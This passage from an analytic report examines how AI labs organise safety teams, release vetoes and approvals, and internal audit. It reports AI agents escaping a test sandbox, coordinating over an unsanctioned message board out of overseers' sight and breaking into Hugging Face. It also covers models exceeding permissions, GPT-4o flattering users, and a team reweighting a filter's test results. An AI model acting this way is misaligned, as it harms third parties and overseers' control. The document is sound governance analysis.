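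The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that neither side disputed the division by subject, that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Constantin's article had relied on that report, and The Next Web admitted in an update that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. In its denial, OpenAI named for the first time the executive to whom this work reported.

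Neither account gives enough detail to establish whether "disbanded" is the right word. A team normally has a head, a budget and regular meetings at which its members compare results. OpenAI still had a head of preparedness in July, hired earlier in the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The spokesperson's statement names the subject leads and Jain but does not mention that post. The team still exists in a different form if the subject leads work under a head of preparedness, but little of it remains if each lead works mainly with researchers in the same field and meets the others in Jain's office.

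The difference matters for risks that cross subjects. Suppose Larch scores just under the alarm level in biology and well above it in cybersecurity. The biology lead would conclude that the model needs no special protection, while the cybersecurity lead would know that it can break into well-defended systems. Those might include the system that holds the helpful-only version of Larch, which would answer the biology questions in full. Somebody has to put the two results together. Constantin wrote that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI's answer implies that Jain holds it, while also being responsible for every other part of safety. The Safety Advisory Group should see it again when the reports arrive, but by then the model is nearly finished.

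By mid-August, OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the "interim". David Robinson, who led the safety transparency team and worked on system cards, resigned in late September. Some headlines gave him Jain's title, including *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik, although the article's text describes his actual role. The article also cites unnamed people who linked his departure to continuing changes in the safety teams. According to Kommersant, Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that he blamed the company's culture and unsafe approaches to developing AI.

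OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company's reply came from "our research leaders", as one would expect now that safety reports to research. The researchers addressed their open letter to directors and to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, bypassing the managers they had worked for. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside body that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to his own post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). A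 link with outside assessors that depends on one employee can break when that employee leaves.

### The case for integration and the case against

Chen defended the July move by arguing that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to a statement Engadget quoted from Wired. Yeniçağ reported two further reasons, that OpenAI now releases models faster and that coordination between separate groups has become harder. When a company releases a model every month or two, a safety organisation that waits for the handover has a few days to do its work, and it spends some of them finding out what the training team did. A safety researcher who helps plan the training run can ask beforehand for a particular log to be kept.

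Integration may also help with the shortages that safety teams complain about. Glaese can move chips from a training experiment to a safety test without persuading anyone else, which Superalignment's leaders could not do even with a public pledge of computing power. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, Chen's argument is that integration makes safety staff more likely to understand what they are reviewing, and that this knowledge matters more than a formal right to object.

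Critics accept much of this but object to the reporting line. Most of what Chen wants comes from having safety staff sit with the training team, attend its meetings and open its logs, and a company can arrange that while a manager outside research appraises them and hears their objections. Changing their manager as well settles disputes faster, and that speed is what worries the critics. If Glaese's testers want two more weeks for Larch and her researchers want to ship on Thursday, she has to choose between two of her own responsibilities. The chief executive then receives a single recommendation from research and safety, and cannot tell whether it conceals a serious disagreement.

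Chen could fairly answer that a safety team's separate reporting line to the top is worth little if nobody in research has to listen to the team, as Superalignment found. He could also point out that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee still exist outside the merged organisation. Their value as a second route depends on whether a tester can take a finding to them directly. If Jain and Glaese decide what the group sees, it does not give the tester a second route.

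Neither side has published the figures that would help settle the matter. A company could record how many days pass between a tester first noting a problem and a decision by someone able to fix it, and how often the chief executive hears conflicting recommendations. If the delay shrinks after a merger and the chief executive still hears some conflicting recommendations, that would support Chen's argument. If the chief executive hears none, either staff agree or they have stopped passing their disagreements up.

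### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic spreads safety work across several parts of the company. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had adequate safeguards and informed the board. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, has been the Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024. He was also chief science officer when he took on the role, so Anthropic too has combined scientific leadership with responsibility for safety in one person. Its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities, was part of the policy organisation under another co-founder, Jack Clark, so its findings could reach a founder without passing through the managers who train Claude. Much of Anthropic's alignment research is done inside the research organisation. The company has published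 much less about who appraises its testers than about who approves decisions.

Google DeepMind has one organisation for AI safety and alignment, which it described in 2024 as covering both long-term research and the safety training of its current Gemini models. Researchers who study how future systems might deceive people therefore share a senior manager with colleagues who are working on the next release. The 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* names three councils above this organisation, the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a compliance council at Google, and says that one or more of them may review the response when a model comes close to a danger threshold. Outsiders cannot easily tell which council makes the final decision or how a researcher would put a matter on its agenda.

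Microsoft comes closest to a central team with members in the product groups, an arrangement it called a "hub-and-spoke" model in 2021. A central Office of Responsible AI writes the rules, and "champions" in engineering and sales groups, who typically have other duties there, help colleagues apply them and pass on difficult cases. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework for its most capable models, executives responsible for AI governance receive the evidence and a recommendation, then make the decision. The newsletter Platformer reported in 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, whose members had worked with product designers, but kept the central office. Such a cut doesn't change the rules, but it leaves fewer people close enough to a product to notice when it breaks them.

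Meta discloses the least about where its testers sit. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. A spokesperson said this would help the company develop and use such technology responsibly on a larger scale, which is close to the reason Chen gave almost three years later. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* sets out which outcomes the company wants to prevent and when it would stop development. It leaves decisions to senior leaders but doesn't describe the levels of management between them and the testers.

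None of the four publishes a full chart of reporting lines for its safety staff, and a chart can be out of date within months. Descriptions of councils and officers are easier to find because companies' safety policies usually cover them. These descriptions explain how a decision is supposed to be settled, but give much less detail about how a tester's doubt reaches the council or officer.

### Missed signs before the Hugging Face break-in

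The best public record of findings not being passed on comes from OpenAI's most serious incident. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had two early chances to act. In late May an internal team noticed models in testing were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* took both dates from the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded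 in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

These two events are different kinds of failure. On 27 June the monitoring worked, and the alert reached people who could have stopped the evaluation, but they judged it unimportant. A second reporting line would not have helped unless they had been obliged to use it. In ordinary companies, security staff are responsible for isolating the test environment, infrastructure staff keep the monitoring running, and researchers own the test. An escape concerns all of them, but each group may see only a small problem. The researcher sees a spoiled test and the infrastructure engineer sees unusual traffic, while a security chief might have recognised an intruder inside the company's network.

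Staff who knew about the message board do not seem to have told Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, or the other executives who respond to security problems. When asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated the admission about hindsight and said the company's continuing work would improve coordination and response.

OpenAI's late discovery in July fits the same pattern. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, the company found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the break-in, and it said so publicly on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Some people at OpenAI had known for weeks that agents were getting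 out of test environments. Whoever contacted Hugging Face on 17 July either did not know this or did not make the connection.

Neither of the August investigations was designed to establish who should have acted. OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing separately how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the models had behaved. It describes agents coordinating the attack on an unsanctioned message board, the same kind of channel that OpenAI's staff had seen behind the June alert, so the sign they dismissed was relevant. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complained that the company's report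 contained almost nothing about its employees' reasoning. Without that, an outsider cannot tell whether the people on call lacked information, lacked authority or wanted to finish the evaluation on time.

OpenAI's remedies are largely technical. It will restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and monitor its models' reasoning more closely, and it wants alerts about certain problems to reach staff within 30 minutes, CyberScoop reported. A fast alert would have made little difference on 27 June, when staff received the warning and carried on. A rule that any escape stops the test, and that only the security chief can restart it, would take the decision to continue away from the people running the evaluation. It would also stop some harmless tests while researchers waited for permission to resume.

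### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and broke its own internal policies. The state blames a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

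If staff ignored the signs, the fault lies in what the company rewards or in who has the right to stop a test, whereas if they missed them, it lies in monitoring and communication. In the published account of 27 June, the people on call noticed the alert, considered it and reached the wrong conclusion, so neither description fits perfectly. Bonta's theory of a culture of haste would explain why they leaned towards carrying on, but so would a run of earlier alerts that had turned out to be trivial.

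The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators details. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that the figure comes from the company and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks. California is asking a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Its two legal claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, which includes misleading the public about safety.

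OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He listed what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company had earlier called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on stepping in quickly when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In his reply, Pusateri did not directly address whether staff followed company policy on 27 June. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. If OpenAI has to hand over internal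 messages as the case proceeds, they may show who received the early alerts and what those people were supposed to do next.

### Why the timing does not show cause

The reorganisation and the break-in came so close together that it is tempting to blame one on the other.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices models reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | Staff on call review an alert and let the evaluation continue |
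| 10 July | Wired reports that OpenAI's safety teams will report to Glaese |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI traces it to its own agents |
| End of July | OpenAI divides preparedness work by subject |

Both known warnings came before the July reorganisation, so the people who handled them worked under the old structure, with Heidecke in charge of safety systems. The attack started a day after the news of the merger, so the appointment of a new vice-president is unlikely to have changed the network's design or the on-call rota by then. The division of preparedness work came later still and cannot have contributed.

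A link is still possible. Staff may have known for weeks that a reorganisation was coming and that their head was leaving, and people unsure who will manage them next month may be slower to press an awkward point. OpenAI's response from 16 July onwards took place under the new structure. Closures in earlier years may also have driven out people who would have recognised the May escape for what it was. To support any of these explanations, an investigator would need to know who received each warning, whom they were required to inform under the rules, and whether the reorganisation changed either.

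Both events may also have had the same causes. Chen cited faster release cycles as a reason to merge the teams. In September, according to Kommersant, an OpenAI representative attributed the incidents to models advancing faster than expected and to insufficient means of detecting misalignment. A company moving too fast for its safety staff may well reorganise them and lose control of a test in the same month without either event causing the other. The merger also came during a wider change in OpenAI's leadership, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

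The 80 or more incidents that OpenAI reported to California would be more useful than the dates of one attack if the company published when each happened and how many tests it was running at the time. A rise after July could still mean only that OpenAI had begun to look harder for incidents. A fairer measure would be the time between an escape and the decision to stop the test. That time could be compared before and after the merger and, if other developers shared their records, with companies that keep their safety teams separate from research.

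## Who can delay or stop a release

Whether a tester's finding can delay a launch depends on what the people who receive it have the right to do, even if it reaches the top of the reporting line. Companies describe these rights with words such as "review", "oversight" and "sign-off", which can mean anything from giving an opinion to blocking a product. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear and the launch date is fixed.

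### Advice, escalation, veto and approval

Suppose Larch is due to launch on Thursday. On Monday evening, an outside biologist gets a usable answer past the misuse filter once in 40 attempts and cannot do it again. The safeguards team needs ten working days to find out whether this was a fluke or a gap that a patient attacker would find within a week.

A reviewer with advisory power gives an opinion, and the chief executive decides. The reviewer writes that the answer was probably a fluke but that the company should wait. Customers are expecting a product, so the chief executive gives more weight to the fluke explanation than to the advice to wait, and Larch launches on Thursday. Advice has more influence when the evidence is strong, because few executives want a record of having ignored it.

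Escalation means taking the matter to someone above the decision-maker, such as a committee of the board. It does not by itself delay the release. If a model launches on Thursday and the committee next meets the following Tuesday, customers will have been using the model for five days when the committee discusses it. A power to escalate can prevent a launch only if the referral suspends the launch or the committee can meet beforehand.

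A reviewer with a veto has to act to stop a launch, and colleagues will expect a reason. One success in 40 attempts that nobody can repeat is a weak reason to stop a launch that hundreds of people have worked on, and a reviewer who blocks one over a fluke will find the next veto harder to defend. So the reviewer may well not object, and Larch would then launch.

If a release needs the reviewer's approval, the reviewer can hold it up simply by not signing. The engineers then have to find better evidence or propose a launch that needs less evidence, perhaps with biology questions switched off for the first two weeks.

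A veto and a required approval have the same result when the reviewer is sure. Suppose the reviewer would veto Larch only if a real gap seemed at least 50% likely, and would sign only if it seemed less than 5% likely. Under either rule, Larch launches at 2% and waits at 70%. At 20%, a reasonable guess after Monday's test, Larch launches on time under the veto and waits under the approval rule. Four out of five such delays would hold back a model with no real gap, which is the main argument against requiring approval.

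Whatever the policy calls it, a reviewer's power over a release depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing and who may proceed over their objection. If the company treats a reviewer's silence after 48 hours as consent, the reviewer has a veto. The reviewer only advises if executives may go ahead without their agreement.

Many published policies don't specify who can delay or stop a release. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve developers' policies, six had conditions for halting both deployment and development, three for deployment alone, two for development alone, and Cohere's had neither. These conditions commit a company to stopping in certain circumstances but don't give any particular person the authority to stop it.

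### OpenAI: an advisory group under a board committee with a veto

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it can ask for deeper tests. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision with the company's leaders even when the group wants further evaluation or stronger protections. A request for more tests therefore delays a release only if the leaders choose to wait for the results.

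The group's role is advisory. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. A chief executive who overrules the group must therefore consider that colleagues may find out.

OpenAI may also lower the standard the group applies in a given area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. An engineering team that wants to ship on Thursday could therefore argue about a competitor's safeguards as well as Larch's.

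California law puts some outside pressure on the decision by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and it records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This resembles a required approval because a launch needs the written justification, but OpenAI writes the justification itself, and the group's advice only informs it.

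The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. Its strongest power comes from an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes this power as explicit authority to require changes in safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model that meets the company's own thresholds.

That is a veto, since a launch can go ahead without the committee's approval. To use it on Larch, the committee would have to hear about the biologist's result by Wednesday. The committee's chair, Kolter, sits only on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, so he has no obligations to the commercial board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial board. Many of the other directors sit on both boards.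 Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Anthropic: two decision-makers and a trust

Under the practice described in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on a release together. This leaves open whether both must agree, which would let the officer withhold approval, or whether the chief executive prevails in a disagreement, which would make the officer only an adviser. Version 2.2 also commits the company to maintaining the officer's post. The policy reached version 3.3 in May 2026, and the changes Anthropic has listed since version 2.2 do not mention moving the decision to anyone else.

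Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, reorganised much of the policy around Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. The reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk one developer's model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. Anthropic set up the Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, to protect its mission.

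This is a clear case of people outside management holding a required approval, but the requirement applies only when Anthropic uses the marginal-risk argument. If its executives conclude that Larch is safe enough in absolute terms, they need no approval from the Trust, so the need for approval depends on which argument they write down. In April, version 3.2 added an outside check on that choice. It lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and it requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly (Anthropic 2026, list of revisions).

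TIME magazine reported in February 2026 that the rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, so METR's count from two months earlier describes a stricter policy than the current one. Under version 3.1, Anthropic's executives can still choose to pause when the policy does not require it, but a worried tester cannot use that provision to demand a pause.

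### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) comes closest on paper to a general approval rule. It defines critical capability levels for misuse, for automated AI research and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, and the company cannot make the model generally available until a governance body finds the case adequate. Without a decision, general release cannot go ahead. The body may be any of the company's three councils, but the framework contains no voting rules and no procedure for a split council, so outsiders cannot tell whether a single doubtful member could delay Larch's release.

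Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2025, evaluators rate each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and the executives for AI governance or their delegates then decide. In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft says it uses descriptions instead of numerical scores to stay flexible while the science is young. This is sensible, but a descriptive threshold such as "meaningful uplift" leaves more room for argument in launch week than a numerical limit of 70 when the model has scored 71.

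| Company | Prepares the evidence | Recommends | Decides | Can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluators and safeguards staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a named delegate | The board, and its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the Risk Report | No separate group named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (as in version 2.2), plus board and Trust where marginal risk is part of the case | The board. The Trust can only replace directors |
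| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Not public | One or more of three councils | Not public |
| Microsoft | Evaluators of the model | Staff who assess the risk | Executives for AI governance or their delegates | The board, under its general authority |

A right to reverse a decision is less useful after launch. A company can withdraw a chatbot in a day or so, but by then someone may have copied a weapon recipe from it, which the company cannot take back.

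### Bing in India, late 2022

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the joint deployment safety board it then had with OpenAI. The two companies needed the board's approval before releasing a powerful new model, which looks like the strongest kind of gate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's new technology, then acknowledged that a small trial had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, though the board approved it later.

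According to Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, OpenAI's directors learned of the breach from an employee, not from management. The employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach, which Altman had not mentioned during the meeting. By then it was weeks or months too late to stop the test. Neither company has publicly said who at Microsoft decided to run it, or whether that person knew that the joint board had to approve.

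The approval requirement failed because it existed only as an agreement. Microsoft had the model and the servers, and nothing in its systems prevented staff from starting the test without the board's approval. An approval rule is much stronger if engineers build it into the systems, so that a new model cannot answer customers until the reviewer enters a key. OpenAI has since built a similar control for stopping models. According to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, its "Control Room" can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, and it works inside the infrastructure that runs the models, so projects do not need their own off switches. The system helps only if the person who has concerns is authorised to give the order.

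### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* how the update had passed its checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery.

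The company had good numbers, but a few people were uneasy about the update. It chose to launch and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, which took about a day.

The testers could advise on the launch but not block it. A veto might not have helped them much, because they would have had only a feeling to justify using it after a successful user trial. If the launch had needed their approval, they could have asked for a few days to work out what was bothering them, and a test for flattery is not hard to write once somebody thinks of it. The Safety Advisory Group had no obvious role either, because the framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and a change to a model's manner would not normally come near the thresholds it sets for those risks.

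OpenAI's account does not name who made the decision. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the doubts came from the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, and that the performance figures outweighed them. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. If the company keeps that promise when performance figures are excellent, testers would move from advising towards having a veto.

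### Astra, August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot show otherwise. It had earlier responded to uncertainty about GPT-4o by launching the model.

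By 18 August, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning for models close to release, put its largest planned training run on hold and started to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power a task needs, had become mandatory for training the most capable models. Nobody had been running such monitoring on the model that escaped in July because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

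OpenAI now also halts a process if safety and research staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new rule requires staff to have a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June the staff on call needed a reason to stop the evaluation and did not find one. OpenAI wants to apply the same principle to training as a whole, but it has not said who could reject the safety documentation it proposes.

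Despite the restrictions, OpenAI began a limited release of Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers who test systems for weaknesses, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The restrictions determined who got the models and under what protections. Limiting access this way may be better than banning a tool that finds flaws before criminals do.

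The timing counts against OpenAI's process. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document when Astra reached that level. It therefore had to work out its rules for the most dangerous class of model after it had already built one. Pachocki and Glaese defended the measures to reporters, but OpenAI has not made public who first argued for the pause, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone in the leadership disagreed.

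### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of a release it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Eight days before the report, a research model in training used a flaw in the network's address system to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. OpenAI has not said that the research model was GPT-6.1 Astra, and the two decisions may have had separate causes.

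This is the clearest example among the four cases of a gate holding. Internal testers presumably raised the concern, since the problem appeared in their tests, and under the framework the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. It is unclear whether the executives wanted to launch against advice. If they read the results and agreed at once, the case shows that OpenAI's leaders will give up a release date when convinced, but not that anyone could have forced them to.

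According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site that drew on TechCrunch, Altman and Brockman wrote later that year that the pause in training had set OpenAI back against competitors, and that they had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. They want common standards so that the more careful company is not at a disadvantage. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Executives who fear that a competitor will get ahead during a delay have a reason to overrule a reviewer even when they respect the reviewer's judgement.

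### Replacing the person who says no

The usual objection to giving safety staff a veto, a natural response to Bing and GPT-4o, is that executives can replace whoever holds it. OpenAI's leaders would not have to dismiss anyone from the Safety Advisory Group, because members serve one-year terms and the leaders choose whether to reappoint them. OpenAI releases a model every month or two, and a member who objects to one in spring may be gone before the following winter's releases.

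Even directors can lose their formal power within days if employees and investors refuse to accept its use. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about AI safety, so the episode did not test a safety veto.

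The objection is right that a veto is only as strong as its holder is hard to remove, but removal can be difficult. If the company has to announce it, customers and regulators will ask why. Removal also may not speed up the launch. If the reviewer holds only a veto, nobody can block Larch once they leave, but if Larch needs the reviewer's approval, it has to wait for a replacement. If finding one takes three weeks, removing the reviewer on Tuesday won't allow a launch on Thursday. A compliant successor could still sign on the first morning, unless the company also requires a written answer to the open finding before anyone lifts a hold.

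A reviewer whom nobody can remove could block harmless models for years without answering to anyone. OpenAI's arrangement with California is perhaps a fair compromise. The committee's right to halt a release rests on an agreement with the state, which executives presumably cannot rewrite on their own, but its members are still directors with duties to the foundation. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is weaker. It includes oversight by an independent committee of each company's board, but Vellante (2026) points out in *The AI control gap* that it creates no public authority that can penalise a company for ignoring the committee.

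Executives may also leave the reviewer in place and change the rules. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews amendments to the Preparedness Framework, but the company's leaders decide on them. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, some of which gave the Trust more to do. The power to amend a policy is therefore stronger than any veto the policy grants, so a veto is more secure when a different body has to agree to amendments. Even a secure veto is of little use to someone who lacks real authority and learns about problems only from the people who want to launch.

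### Anthropic after its share listing

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and later revisions set out who can elect and remove its directors. The Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven. Through a company called Founder LLC, the seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public investors together have 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

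New shareholders therefore cannot vote out a board for delaying a model. They can sell their shares, and a falling price may influence executives and staff who own stock. The Trust kept its power over the board majority after the listing but gained no say in ordinary releases. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions.

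The people who make decisions about a model are also prominent in the ownership structure. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, hold two of the seven votes, and neither can control the founders' vote alone. But a Responsible Scaling Officer who is a co-founder is much harder to push aside than an employee with a one-year term, and also has more to gain from the company's success.

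The filing drew attention to a safety and risk committee on the board. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). In Narasimhan's industry, a regulator must approve each product before sale. A second *Anthropic IPO* article from Financial Express mentions a proposed $3 million share purchase involving Liddell. The Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so its nominating committee need not be fully independent, and the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it.

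Suppose that Anthropic had made Larch and the Trust wanted to stop Thursday's launch. The trustees could not order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could ask the four directors they elect to act, and those four could outvote the other three. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them, and customers would probably have Larch before the new board could act. The threat of replacement may make directors listen earlier, but it depends on trustees whom the founders initially helped to choose. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

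A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice, but thought the law would not be the obstacle. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with the public's, so its board could dismiss the chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court if it had followed a reasonable process. Anthropic's prospectus now also warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, so directors who hold back a profitable model can point out that shareholders knew this when they bought.

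## Checking work you helped to build: self-review and internal audit

Most of what a release committee reads about a safeguard comes from the people who built it. Suppose Larch's safeguards team designs a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. The same team picks the test, runs it and writes the result into the system card. The filter blocks 480 of the test's 500 harmful requests, or 96%. The team rereads the 20 misses, decides that 15 were too ambiguous to count as harmful, and removes them. The filter has now blocked 480 of 485 requests, so the team reports 99%.

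Everyone involved may have acted in good faith. Each overlap between jobs still allows a particular error:

- Designing the filter and choosing the test: the team tests for the attacks it had in mind when it designed the filter. If it never thought of a user who spreads one request over six harmless-looking messages, neither the filter nor the test covers that user.
- Designing the filter and running the test: the team sets up the filter the way it is meant to work. Product staff may later ship it with a looser setting that annoys fewer customers.
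- Choosing the test and running it: the team can change the test after seeing the score. A colleague with no stake in the filter might have removed three requests instead of 15, which would give a failure rate of 3.4% instead of 1%.
- Running the test and writing it up: the team decides which details matter. "Blocked 99% of harmful requests" leaves out the 15 removals, and a reader of the system card has no way to discover them.

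A developer can remove most of these overlaps with little effort. Another team can write the requests and keep them secret, and before anybody sees a score, the company can set the rules for removing a request. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that a separate team sometimes runs a test of this kind before release, with prompts that the developers have not seen. During training, however, the people who develop a model often evaluate it too. He thinks they may play down a worrying result, perhaps without realising it, because they have strong reasons to release the model quickly.

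### Where safety teams fit in the three lines model

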